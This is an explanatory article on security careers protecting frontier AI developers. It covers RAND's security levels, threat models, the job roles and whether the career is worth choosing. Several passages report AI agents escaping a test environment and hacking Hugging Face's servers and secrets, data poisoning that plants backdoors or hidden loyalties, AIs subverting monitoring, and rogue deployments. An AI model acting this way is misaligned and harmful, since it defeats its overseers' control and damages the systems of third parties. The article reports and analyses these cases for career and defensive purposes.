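# Security careers protecting frontier AI

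## What security staff at AI developers protect, and from whom

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the best performance available, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. Its security team tries to stop people from stealing, altering or disabling what the company has built. Security professionals call these goals confidentiality, integrity and availability. Public discussion of AI developers' security focuses mostly on confidentiality, because a company can't take back a stolen copy of a model the way it can rebuild a damaged server.

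Security work starts from a threat model, a statement of what the team protects, who might attack it, and how. Much of what is unusual about the job at an AI developer comes from what the team protects.

### What a thief would take

Most threat models at these companies centre on the model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model behaves. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, puts the weights first mostly because of cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words) on the estimate RAND used. Someone who steals the weights avoids the cost of training and needs only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure that the developer fixed before training. RAND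 thought the architecture was harder to keep secret than the weights and perhaps recoverable from them. The thief also escapes the developer's restrictions and monitoring. By RAND's count, one of the most capable models of its time has already leaked permanently at least once, and arguably twice; the news reports it cites concern a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. The size of frontier weights helps defenders, because they run to terabytes and a copy that large is easier to notice on its way out.

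Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better. They exist in code, documents and people's heads, and some can be explained in a short conversation. According to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), stolen model weights give a rival a working model at once, while a stolen insight helps it build several generations of models, provided it has the chips, data and engineers to use the insight.

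A break-in at OpenAI in July 2026 suggests that a developer's algorithmic secrets and model weights can be stored separately. Three researchers from the security company Hacktron, with help from Anthropic's Claude models, got into OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into a private code repository. Unnamed people familiar with OpenAI's architecture, cited in Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, said the repository held the company's algorithmic secrets, but did not think it held the weights. Hacktron couldn't say for certain what the repository was for, because its researchers stopped once they saw that they could reach sensitive data. OpenAI's review found "limited reads" of repository metadata and code changes.

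The break-in also exposed customer data. According to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, Hacktron could open the accounts of some users of OpenAI's community forum, read their conversations with ChatGPT, and potentially reach the email and Slack accounts those users had connected. A criminal would find blackmail material and business secrets there, though a spy might care more about which users worked at OpenAI.

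For training data, tampering is a bigger worry than theft. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial aggregators, so a thief gains little they couldn't get elsewhere. But an attacker who can add material to it may "poison" the model. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours lists the possible results in *AI security*: a backdoor (a hidden trigger that sets off harmful behaviour), worse performance on chosen inputs, false beliefs, or a "secret loyalty" that makes a system work towards the attacker's goals. Poisoning takes no data out of the company, so alarms for stolen files would not go off.

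Stealing the weights of an unreleased model gives a thief abilities that nobody can buy. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed its model Mythos, claiming that the model had found vulnerabilities and exploits in every major operating system and web browser. 80,000 Hours notes that people dispute how dangerous the later public version was, but anyone who stole the weights in April would have had the model Anthropic was holding back. Security staff also protect physical products before launch. OpenAI, for example, has advertised for a *Secure Manufacturing & Stealth Investigator* to build an investigative capability around unreleased products and prototypes.

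Rivals can also learn from a model without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains a cheaper model to imitate a stronger one's outputs. Records of the stronger model's step-by-step reasoning make good training material, which is why companies hide them. Townsend (2026), in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals*, reported a flaw in how OpenAI's systems condense long sessions. The security firm Xint says the flaw let researchers move reasoning records from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper. Xint showed that the method was possible but did not show that a rival had used it.

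### RAND's attackers and security levels

People in this field now describe attackers and defences in terms from the 2024 RAND report. It ranks attackers by resources, with little regard for motive. Its five classes, OC1 to OC5 (for "operational capacity"), run from a hobbyist with a few free days to the intelligence service of a great power. Each class has a matching security level, SL1 to SL5. For each level, the table gives the attacker it should stop and one measure from RAND's much longer lists.

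| Level | What the level means | Attacker's resources for one operation | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateurs (OC1) | One person with some professional knowledge, several days, up to $1,000 | A second proof of identity on top of the password |
| SL2 | Likely stops most opportunistic professionals (OC2) | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights stay on servers, never on laptops |
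| SL3 | Likely stops crime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with real access | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading state services (OC4) | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state powers | Confidential computing |
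| SL5 | Could plausibly claim to stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states (OC5) | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | Outside production use, weights stay on a completely isolated network |

Confidential computing, the SL4 entry, uses hardware to keep data encrypted and isolated while a chip processes it, so that even the machine's operator can't read it. Each level includes everything below it. RAND also asks for independent layers of defence, two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, so that one failure doesn't cause a breach.

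In the definitions that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint, the top cyber-capable nations can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of operations are run at OC5. A developer with weights worth stealing should probably plan for OC4 attacks. The definition of SL5 is worded more weakly than those of the other levels ("could plausibly" instead of "likely"), and RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5 and that doing so would probably take help from national security agencies. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* reports that two unnamed people put both companies at or just below SL3 in December 2026, and that Reuters could not verify the claim.

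The scale puts disgruntled researchers in the same class as criminal syndicates because defending against either costs about the same, though the measures only partly overlap. SL2 does not cover insiders, even though RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. A company can therefore fully meet SL2 without any real defense against theft by an employee.

RAND also lists 38 routes by which an attacker could reach the weights, in nine categories. Only 15 of the routes fall into the four categories that most people picture as hacking: running unauthorised code, compromising existing credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens that prove who someone is), undermining the access-control system, and bypassing it altogether. Another five make up a category specific to AI, which includes distillation. The remaining 18 fall under supply-chain attacks, unauthorised physical access,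 human intelligence (bribing, pressuring or planting people) and hard-to-get access to data or networks, such as eavesdropping. Strength in one category doesn't make up for weakness in another, since an excellent network team does nothing about a bribed technician, and this is the main reason the list of jobs is so varied.

RAND's scores for how feasible each attack route is are a rough average of the opinions of 32 experts it interviewed, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies and six national security officials. The experts mostly agreed on the four hacking categories but differed widely on physical, supply-chain and human routes. On the AI-specific routes, they agreed mainly that nobody knew. They were most divided at the top of the scale, where some thought the SL3 measures were enough against everyone and others thought no system would ever seriously hinder an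 OC5 operation. The experts may also have underestimated the threat, because officials told RAND that victims and governments never reveal the vast majority of the top-tier state attacks they know of. The levels are therefore a considered guess, and are much more useful for comparing companies than as a guarantee. They also cover only the theft of weights, not poisoned data, sabotage or misuse by paying customers.

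### Defending against the developer's own agents

RAND's five classes of attacker all consist of people, but developers now also have to worry about AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own with access to tools and networks. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI said its own AI systems had broken out of a test environment and hacked into another AI company. That disclosure is hard to reconcile with the claim in 80,000 Hours' 2026 guide that AI systems can't yet launch sophisticated attacks from end to end without human help.

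In security terms, an agent like this is an insider, because it holds valid credentials and sits behind the outer defences. But it may have wider access than any single employee and act across many systems before a human can step in, and software built to spot suspicious staff may miss it. Researchers call the work of containing a system that might act against its developer "AI control". Much of this work is ordinary security practice, such as giving each agent only the permissions its task requires, isolating test environments, and keeping logs that the agent can't edit. An agent can also cause a leak without misbehaving. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a coding assistant with broad access may show an employee material that the company meant to keep from that employee.

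### The posts

Employers' adverts are the best public evidence of how these threats shape security jobs. Anthropic's advert for a *Security Engineer, Detection & Response*, as it stood in January 2026, describes a role that covers threats from external attacks to insiders, with an on-call rota and a base salary of $300,000 to $405,000. It lists three years' experience in software engineering, or five in detection, incident response or threat hunting. An older OpenAI advert, for an *Insider Risk Investigator*, lists five years in insider-threat analysis, cybersecurity or a similar field. For the other posts in the table, the earlier careers shown are those whose skills match the measures that RAND lists, so they are a looser guide.

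| What the post protects | Likely attacker | Post | Typical earlier career |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage, training clusters, the service that customers use | Criminal groups and state services working over the network | Infrastructure and cloud security engineer | Cloud platform, reliability or network engineering |
| Any system under attack right now | Anyone, from opportunists to employees | Detection and response engineer | Software engineering, incident response, threat hunting |
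| Accounts and permissions of staff and AI agents | Holders of stolen credentials; agents with too much access | Identity and access engineer | Running sign-on and permission systems at a large company |
| Weights while chips process them | Leading state services; compromised suppliers | Hardware security engineer | Chip or firmware design, applied cryptography |
| Data centres, offices, prototypes | Intruders, thieves, planted visitors | Physical security specialist | Military, police or guarding of sensitive sites |
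| Algorithmic insights, unreleased products | Employees, contractors, and whoever recruits them | Insider-risk investigator | Insider-threat analysis, corporate or government investigations |
| Early warning for all of the above | State groups, criminals, people who misuse the models | Threat intelligence analyst or engineer | Malware analysis, government intelligence |
| Training data, model safeguards, containment of agents | Data poisoners, distillers, the developer's own AI | Security researcher | Offensive security (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses), academic research |
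| The whole company | All of these | Chief information security officer (CISO) | Leading security at a large technology firm or agency |

These roles overlap more than a table suggests. OpenAI's *Security Engineer, Insider Threat Detection & Response* describes an engineering job on the same problem the investigator works on, and on small teams one person does the work of several rows. Threat intelligence has the broadest scope. Anthropic's threat intelligence advert, *Security Engineer* (2026), calls the company "one of the most interesting targets in the world" for nation-state and advanced criminal attackers. This is recruiting language, but it fits RAND's account. A more senior version of the job at Anthropic includes exchanging intelligence with peer companies and government partners. The team in OpenAI's *Technical Threat Investigator, Threat Intel Engineering* pursues people who misuse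 the company's models as well as people who try to break in.

### How far this is ordinary corporate security

On most days, much of the security work at an AI developer draws on conventional skills. RAND expected most security experts to recognise the majority of its 38 attack routes, and its first two security levels consist largely of good industry practice, such as prompt software updates, email protection and strong sign-on. 80,000 Hours says the methods and mindset carry over, and that many jobs with "AI security" in the title are conventional cybersecurity with AI tools. The Hacktron break-in also involved familiar security problems. It began with a bug in third-party forum software and went further because sign-in tokens from the forum also worked on ChatGPT. OpenAI narrowed the tokens' permissions and revoked the affected ones, a fix any competent identity engineer at a bank would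 have recognised.

The clearest difference from ordinary corporate security is the attacker. An ordinary company can often get by with being harder to attack than its neighbours, because criminals after money will move on to easier targets. A state that wants one developer's weights can't get them from an easier target. RAND observed that commercial threat models often leave out high-priority state operations. For SL4, it calls for a security team with direct experience of such attackers and the skill to find zero-days, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

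The developer also can't simply lock the weights away. Customers query the model around the clock, so the weights have to sit behind an internet-facing service, and researchers need to work with them too. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with authorised access must fall to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A security engineer at a developer will have a version of this argument every week, usually with a researcher working to a deadline.

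Some of the tools don't exist yet. In mid-2024 RAND judged confidential computing for AI feasible in the near term but not ready for production, and it said several SL5 measures still needed developing. Part of the work is therefore closer to engineering research than to buying and configuring products. What the team builds may also become outdated quickly as models improve. Claude Opus 4.8 found the forum bug for Hacktron but couldn't exploit it. Anthropic released Opus 5 that same evening, and by the next day the new model had produced a working attack. Mohan Pedhapati, one of the three researchers, told CBS News that the job took under three days with Claude and would have taken him two to three months alone. That is his own estimate, and he stands to benefit from the story.

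## Deciding whether security is the best use of a career in AI safety

AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI from causing large-scale harm. People can work on it through technical research, policy, grant-making and many other jobs, so showing that security work is useful doesn't show that it is the best choice. The case for choosing security rests on four claims: many AI catastrophes would involve a security failure, developers' defences are too weak for the attackers they face, few people have the skills to strengthen them, and one more capable person would change the outcome. The last claim gets the least attention and has the weakest evidence.

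### How the argument developed

In 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser, both then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who want their money and careers to do as much good as possible. They expected states and other well-funded attackers to target the leading AI projects. They warned that malicious or careless people might steal extremely powerful AI and be the first to deploy it. Theft could also intensify a race between developers, leaving less time for testing and for alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend).

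Open Philanthropy had been trying since February 2018 to hire a security expert to help the organisations it funds, without success. Security professionals repeatedly told the foundation that it was a seller's market. Good candidates could earn six or seven figures running large teams elsewhere, and the foundation had trouble competing because the job was unusual and it had little standing in the field. Open Philanthropy's Zabel and Muehlhauser guessed that work on catastrophic risks needed between 3 and 15 security experts at the time. They thought the number would more likely than not pass 25 within ten years, and that it was at least plausible it would pass 75.

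They wrote that a member of a security team could do a lot of good if that person was better at the job than whoever would otherwise have had it, or understood the dangers of AI better. They suggested a career switch only to people who could accept not finding a directly relevant job within a couple of years.

Zabel and Muehlhauser's demand forecast now looks low. In 2022 Anthropic's security team was two part-time people, including Jeffrey Ladish. In his talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), Ladish said the team had grown to a few dozen by February 2024 and would soon double. Anthropic alone may have passed the ten-year figure in half the time. But the forecast counted only people focused on catastrophic risk, and it's unclear how many of Anthropic's engineers would fit that description.

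In an earlier career review for 80,000 Hours, Bloomfield made a more modest case. He described security as a support function, a bit like operations, whose value depends on how much good the protected organisation does. AI developers were only one of his examples, alongside biosecurity researchers, grant-makers and governments. He thought the career was unlikely to do harm, because preventing attacks generally makes the world safer even when the potential victim does little good. His main warning was about security theatre. Many organisations have a security team mostly to satisfy compliance rules, and people on those teams often realise they are changing very little.

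In its 2026 review, 80,000 Hours treats security as direct work on AI risk and describes most of the worst outcomes as "downstream of security failures". Its examples are a state stealing model weights to carry out cyberattacks, terrorists bypassing a model's safeguards to design a virus, an AI quietly subverting the systems that monitor it, and a major power setting off an arms race with a secret training run. Security work now includes defending against attacks by the AI itself, as well as verification, meaning technical checks that companies and states are following the rules on AI.

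The intended reader has changed too. Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people worried about catastrophe would learn security. 80,000 Hours now mainly addresses experienced security professionals, because it thinks they can learn what they need to know about AI much faster than an AI specialist can learn security. It says this career may be the best way for people well suited to it to have a social impact.

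The claim about catastrophes has grown so broad that it supports less than it seems to. A secret training run in another country is a security failure only in a loose sense, and nobody on a developer's security team could stop one. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, made a narrower claim in an interview that appears in 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* (2025). He said that almost every story he could tell of the future going well involved nobody evil stealing the weights. A thief can retrain a stolen model to undo whatever its developer did to make it safe. Ladish's research group stripped the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. On Karnofsky's view, a good outcome requires good security, but it may also require much else, so his claim doesn't by itself rank security above alignment research.

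### How good the defences are now

Developers don't publish which of RAND's security levels they meet, so outsiders have to estimate.

| Who made the estimate | When | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, formerly on Anthropic's security team | February 2024 | Most developers between SL2 and SL3 | His "informed guess"; he had left Anthropic in 2022 |
| Belfield, University of Cambridge | September 2024 | No company meets SL3 | One sentence, with no method given |
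| Thiergart, co-lead of the SL5 Task Force | May 2025 | Most finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, a few perhaps starting on SL4, some much lower | Her own estimate |
| Two unnamed people, in the Daily Sabah article | December 2026 | OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3 | Reuters could not verify it |

Belfield (2024) made his remark in passing while proposing stricter rules in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Thiergart (2025) spoke in *Security* as co-lead of a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to be able to adopt SL5 within three years.

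The four estimates are close, and together they suggest that developers can handle ordinary criminals but not a determined state. They also suggest slow progress over nearly three years, although the comparison is inexact because "most developers" and "OpenAI and Anthropic" are different groups. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because AI security is a small field in which people share offices and write papers together. Ladish, for example, said that conversations with RAND's researchers had shaped his thinking. He and Thiergart also lead organisations that argue for stronger protection. None of the four estimates is based on a published audit.

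Actual thefts would be better evidence than estimates. But according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, no theft of model weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, and none seems to have been confirmed since. This is compatible with the Meta and Mistral leaks that RAND counted if a leak by someone who had permission to hold a copy doesn't count as theft. The report also found that security varied from company to company.

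Ladish expects that states have already stolen model weights. He argues that most state attacks go undetected, and his evidence is that few of the targets named in leaked records from the US National Security Agency ever turned up in public disclosures. He also points to thefts from victims that had strong reasons to protect themselves. Chinese attackers stole plans for the F-35 fighter, whose intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, by breaking into less secure contractors first. Chinese state attackers also stole 22 million records from the US government's personnel office, which held the results of background investigations.

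These cases show that a capable state can steal well-guarded secrets, but they don't show that any state has stolen a frontier model. More evidence of weak defences has emerged in 2026. The OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July ran code on 41 of its production servers. They also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

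### What one more person changes

Karnofsky said that demand for security people was "crazily out ahead of the supply". 80,000 Hours describes a general shortage that is most acute in infrastructure security, verification and hardware, and for people with both long security experience and a real understanding of machine learning. It also finds far more junior people than senior ones. Much of this evidence comes from funders and career advisers who have seen the hiring problem up close, but who also have a reason to stress it because they would like more people to apply.

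An employer short of security staff may not need people who care about AI risk. A reader of Bloomfield's review asked why organisations couldn't hire ordinary professionals and explain what was special about their situation. A reply gave two examples of how that can fail. One company with altruistic goals hired contractors to protect its mission, and they wrote policies telling staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. When asked what AI developers should do about theft by a hostile state, a security chief at a large technology firm suggested buying cyber insurance, which would cover the developer's loss but do nothing for anyone else.

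The questioner conceded the point but argued that if the problem is that professionals don't understand the purpose, a few advisers who do could brief many contractors, so the field would need relatively few such people. That seems right for small non-profits. It's less convincing for a frontier developer, where staff make trade-offs between security and research speed daily and an outside adviser wouldn't be present.

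An invented example shows how much depends on who else would have taken the job. Suppose a developer faces a 10% chance each year that someone steals its weights, and a 100-person security team cuts this to 5%. On average, each person removes 0.05 percentage points of risk. The early hires fix the worst problems, so suppose the last hire removes only a fifth of the average. That is 0.01 percentage points, or a one-in-10,000 chance of preventing a theft each year. There don't seem to be any public measurements that could replace these numbers.

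The new hire gets credit for the whole 0.01 points if the post would otherwise have stayed empty, but only a tenth of that if the company would have found someone 90% as good. The table shows both adjustments for two invented costs of a theft: $10 billion, roughly a large commercial loss, and $1 trillion, representing a disaster that affects many people outside the company.

| Who would otherwise have had the job | Theft risk removed per year | Value if a theft costs $10 billion | Value if a theft costs $1 trillion |
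|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.01 points | $1 million | $100 million |
| Someone half as good | 0.005 points | $500,000 | $50 million |
| Someone 90% as good | 0.001 points | $100,000 | $10 million |
| Someone just as good | 0 | $0 | $0 |

If the smaller figure is right, a nearly replaceable engineer adds less value in a year than the $300,000 base salary at the bottom of the range in Anthropic's detection and response advert. If the larger one is right, the same engineer adds more than thirty times that salary. Two people who agree about everything to do with security can therefore still disagree about the career, because one thinks a stolen model would be a business setback and the other thinks it could be a catastrophe.

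The example also ignores that a candidate who loses the job to someone better will probably do useful work elsewhere, perhaps at another developer, which makes the true gain larger than the table shows. But a thief who fails at one company may succeed at a weaker one. Ladish similarly argues that every additional developer is another place to attack and that some will always lag behind. If half of the thieves a team turned away stole something equally good elsewhere, every figure in the table would halve.

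### Commercial incentives and automation

A developer that has spent billions of dollars on a model has good reason to guard it whether or not idealistic people apply for its security jobs. Ladish thinks commercial incentives might get companies to SL3, and some of them to SL4, but very probably not to SL5. He roughly guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, so any company that paid for it would fall behind rivals that didn't. He concludes that companies won't reach SL5 without heavy government involvement.

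If Ladish is right, a safety-minded applicant adds least on work the company would pay for anyway, such as running sign-on systems, and most on defences against states. Those defences protect people who aren't customers, so spending on them is harder for the company to justify. Thiergart suggests changing the incentive directly, for instance by giving companies cheaper power or exemptions from building rules once they reach a certain security level.

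Automation also threatens the career. Erik Bernhardsson, co-founder of the AI infrastructure company Modal, says his firm already uses frontier models to partly replace expensive outside security consultants, according to Newcomer's *For Startups Facing the AI Safety Uproar, Cybersecurity Looms Larger*. By the time someone finishes two years of retraining, models could have taken over the entry-level work.

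The Hugging Face attack partly supports that worry. Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks* cites unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the models needed hours for an attack that would usually take a talented hacker a couple of weeks. Defence also sped up, with better tools than defenders would have had a year earlier. Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test* reports that Hugging Face said it detected and analysed the intrusion largely with its own AI. But safety guardrails on proprietary models blocked its requests for help with the forensic work, a problem nobody had planned for, and it ended up using a Chinese model.

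Cheaper tools can also create work. Jean-Denis Greze, co-founder of the AI assistant company Town, told Newcomer that continuous security monitoring used to be too expensive but is now worth doing. Some tasks also require physical presence. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) notes that an AI agent needs human help to plug in a USB device, follow someone through a secure door or read a password in a notebook. Physical security, hardware and insider investigations will probably take longer to automate than routine code review. That's a guess about a fast-moving technology, and 80,000 Hours lists a short shelf life among the career's drawbacks.

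### What a stolen model is worth

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. If these open-weight models are nearly as good as closed ones, a thief could wait for a comparable open model instead of stealing a closed one. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on a combined measure of capability from the research organisation Epoch AI. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) say in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that two open Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that built Anthropic's revenue. They don't discuss security careers, but if they are right, a stolen model is worth less than it used to be.

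How far open models lag depends on what one measures. Epoch AI earlier put the lag at three months, but in October 2026 it found that open models trailed by six to seven months in cyber capabilities (*Open-weight models*), where a stolen model could do some of the most direct damage. Public benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public with private tests and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. It also notes that the private tests may overstate the gap, because outside companies often host the open models for these tests and may run them badly.

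All of these comparisons cover models the public can use. The most valuable thing to steal is an unreleased model, such as Anthropic's Mythos in April 2026, and the gap for such a model is longer by the weeks or months the developer holds it back.

Chinese developers also need scarce chips to catch up. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest AI chips to train a frontier model and that Huawei could give him 16,000. A company in that position has more reason to steal a finished model. Some of the apparent catching-up may also come from copying. Senior US officials accuse Chinese companies of "stealing" by distillation, though Transformer cautions that nobody knows how much of the Chinese model Kimi's ability comes from it. Security staff who prevent distillation may therefore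 be part of the reason Chinese developers are still behind.

Thiergart answers the objection by pointing to sabotage rather than theft. If American and Chinese developers were equally advanced and both had begun using AI to do most of the research on the next AI, progress could speed up so much that a side disrupted for a few weeks would permanently fall behind. Each side would have a strong motive to damage the other's models or training data, perhaps so gradually that the victim didn't notice. This argument depends on her forecast of very rapid automated research. But it shows that a small gap between models doesn't make security pointless, and it is a reason to value staff who protect the integrity of training over those who only guard the weights.

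### When the strongest states get in anyway

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, raised the most discouraging objection with Karnofsky, though he said he didn't believe it himself. The objection is that even if a developer mounted the greatest computer security effort in history and raised the cost of stealing its model to a billion dollars, China would still find that cheap, so perhaps the honest advice is not to train such models at all.

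Karnofsky didn't see how that could work unless everyone in the world agreed to stop forever. He also argued that security isn't all or nothing. Better defences make a theft slower, more expensive and more likely to fail. They also raise the chance of getting caught, which would matter a lot if governments ever set serious penalties for stealing AI. Ladish similarly thinks leading states can break into almost any target but have to choose which ones to attack, because an undisclosed software flaw costs millions of dollars to find and may become useless once somebody notices it being used.

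The short lead of closed models weakened the case for guarding them, but it supports Karnofsky's argument here. If a stolen model is ahead of the free alternatives for only four to seven months, a defence that delays the thief by that long removes most of the benefit of stealing it, so security staff don't have to keep a state out forever. Thiergart makes a similar argument about defending against a superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability. She thinks that nobody could contain it indefinitely, but that strong containment would still give people time to find something better.

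### Protecting a company that may do harm

Successful security work helps an AI developer keep its lead, so someone who thinks developers are racing recklessly may not want to do it. 80,000 Hours acknowledges that secure AI that does what its owner wants could still fuel an arms race or help whoever controls it seize power. Ladish wants governments closely involved in protecting AI, but he is also "quite worried" about a government gaining a monopoly over one of the most powerful technologies ever.

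Zabel and Muehlhauser thought security would ease a race, because theft lets a pursuer catch up and pushes the leader to hurry. That is plausible, but a leader that feels safe could also use the time to press ahead. 80,000 Hours replies, more convincingly, that states can't agree to limit AI unless each can check what the others are building. Engineers who design those checks, such as chips that can prove their location, work directly on the problem of the race. Karnofsky answers that people with good values should control the most powerful systems. Security only serves that goal if the people in control have good values, which an applicant has to judge for each employer.

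The objection therefore matters more for choosing an employer than for deciding whether to work in security. Someone who trusts a developer's leaders can accept Bloomfield's view that preventing theft rarely does harm, while someone who sees the developer as a main source of the danger could use the same skills in verification, at a government institute, or at a non-profit such as Redwood Research, which works on AI control.

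### What the field's own experts would work on first

In a 2026 paper, Gekker and colleagues from the security company Irregular, RAND, Redwood Research and several other organisations tried to rank the work itself. They first interviewed five senior experts, out of 30 invited, and drew up a list of about 60 possible projects. At a workshop, 14 people (seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society) added ideas and then scored each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched public sources for existing work on each one.

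For cost-effectiveness, the researchers combined the three inputs in a formula:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The "+ 1" stands for the new project. If four groups already work on a problem, a new one gets credit for one-fifth of the progress. After merging projects that overlapped, the researchers published these two lists.

| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
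|---|---|---|
| 1 | National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | Hub of AI security tools and guidance |
| 2 | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports | Specifications for top-tier red-teaming (authorised mock attacks) |
| 3 | Permission frameworks for AI agents | Incident response playbooks |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management framework for AI agents |
| 5 | AI that writes more secure code | Threat models of AI attacking its own host systems |
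| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing of threat intelligence and incident reports |
| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies and systems | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Tamper-proof hardware module for weights | Analysis linking AI capabilities to effects on society |
| 9 | Mathematical proof of security properties | Standard vocabulary for the field |
| 10 | Risk management framework for AI agents | Government background checks for sensitive staff |

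Only two entries appear in both columns, and most of the difference between the columns comes from the formula. Confidential computing scored 42.73 for importance and the resource hub scored 8.75. But the hub scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness, against 0.02 for confidential computing, because a hub is easy to build and few people are building one. These scores are for whole projects, so they can mislead someone choosing a job. A chip designer who left confidential computing to curate the hub would be wasting a scarce skill.

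The exact order of the importance list doesn't mean much either. Before averaging, the researchers converted the scores of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, to match the scoring guide's descriptions. A single expert who moved from 4 to 5 therefore added 90 points to a project's total, which would raise the average by about 6.4 points with 14 people voting and by more with fewer. The deterrence strategy in first place scored 46.89 and secure code generation in fifth scored 41.00, so one changed vote could have moved secure code generation to first. The researchers list the small groups, their reliance on professional networks and the stretched scale as limitations.

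Some authors stand to gain from the results, and they disclose this. Gil Gekker, Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo work at Irregular, which sells red-teaming, security assessments and audits to AI developers and governments, and Lahav and Nevo own shares in it. Irregular's staff also helped design the interviews and the workshop. Everett Smith co-founded Watertight AI, which makes monitoring tools for AI agents, and several of the entries on agents are closely related to that business. RAND had independent reviewers read the disclosures and look for signs of influence.

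On the unmerged cost-effectiveness scores, auditing protocols came second and red-teaming specifications third, and both closely match what Irregular sells. The workshop's experts disagreed more about the importance of red-teaming specifications than about any other published item, with a standard deviation of 1.22 on the five-point scale, and agreed most about confidential computing, at 0.52. An engineer who wants work that the field broadly agrees is important therefore has a stronger case for confidential computing than for red-teaming specifications.

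## Moving from conventional cybersecurity into AI security

80,000 Hours advises experienced security professionals to start applying for AI security jobs right away. It considers AI easier to learn than security, describes the AI knowledge they need as mostly conceptual, and thinks newcomers to most roles need little or none of it when they start. This advice suits some backgrounds and roles much better than others, so it helps to first compare current skills with what an AI developer needs.

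### What carries over

| Current specialism | Typical task at an AI developer | What carries over | What to learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud | Protect training clusters and the copies of the weights they save | Separating accounts, locking down storage, hardening servers | How training jobs run across thousands of chips, and where copies of the weights end up |
| Identity | Limit which people, programs and AI agents can read the weights | Short-lived credentials, minimum permissions, access reviews | Permissions for agents that act for a person but choose their own steps |
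| Network | Notice or block a very large file on its way out | Dividing networks into zones, filtering outgoing traffic | Cluster networks that bypass the operating system for speed, and its firewall with it |
| Detection | Spot a thief, an insider or a misbehaving agent in the logs | Log pipelines, writing alerts, threat hunting | What normal research looks like, since researchers move huge files for good reasons |
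| Hardware | Keep weights encrypted while chips process them | Firmware review, secure start-up, tamper evidence | The memory and drivers of AI chips |
| Cryptography | Prove which software and model a machine is running | Key management, signatures, protocol review | Proving facts about a training run without revealing the weights |
| Threat modelling | Decide which attacks on the whole company matter most | Listing assets, attackers and routes | Planning for state attackers, and treating the model itself as a possible attacker |
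| Incident response | Contain a break-in or a runaway agent | Triage, preserving evidence, briefing executives | Cutting off many agents at once, and deciding when to take a model offline |

Identity specialists probably have the least to relearn. Over-broad sign-in tokens let Hacktron move from a forum into ChatGPT accounts, and an agent with over-broad permissions poses a similar problem. Detection engineers may find the move harder than it looks, because their alerts depend on knowing what normal behaviour is, and a researcher copying terabytes at 3 a.m. may be doing legitimate work.

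Abbey Chaver, who works at Coefficient Giving (the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy), has tried to work out where these skills are most needed. Her shortlist has five problems:

- protecting model weights and algorithms from theft and tampering
- authorisation systems that prevent misuse
- secure ways to verify what computing power is used for
- methods for using AI workers that nobody fully trusts
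- preventing, detecting and responding to "rogue deployments", in which an AI runs outside its developer's control

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced work on the shortlist, equal to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time staff. She estimates that 150 to 200 people work on securing critical infrastructure, which she considers important but relatively well resourced, along with AI red-teaming and tests of models' hacking ability. She calls her investigation relatively shallow and says she probably missed work that isn't public. Much of what developers' own security teams do isn't public, so the real gap could be smaller.

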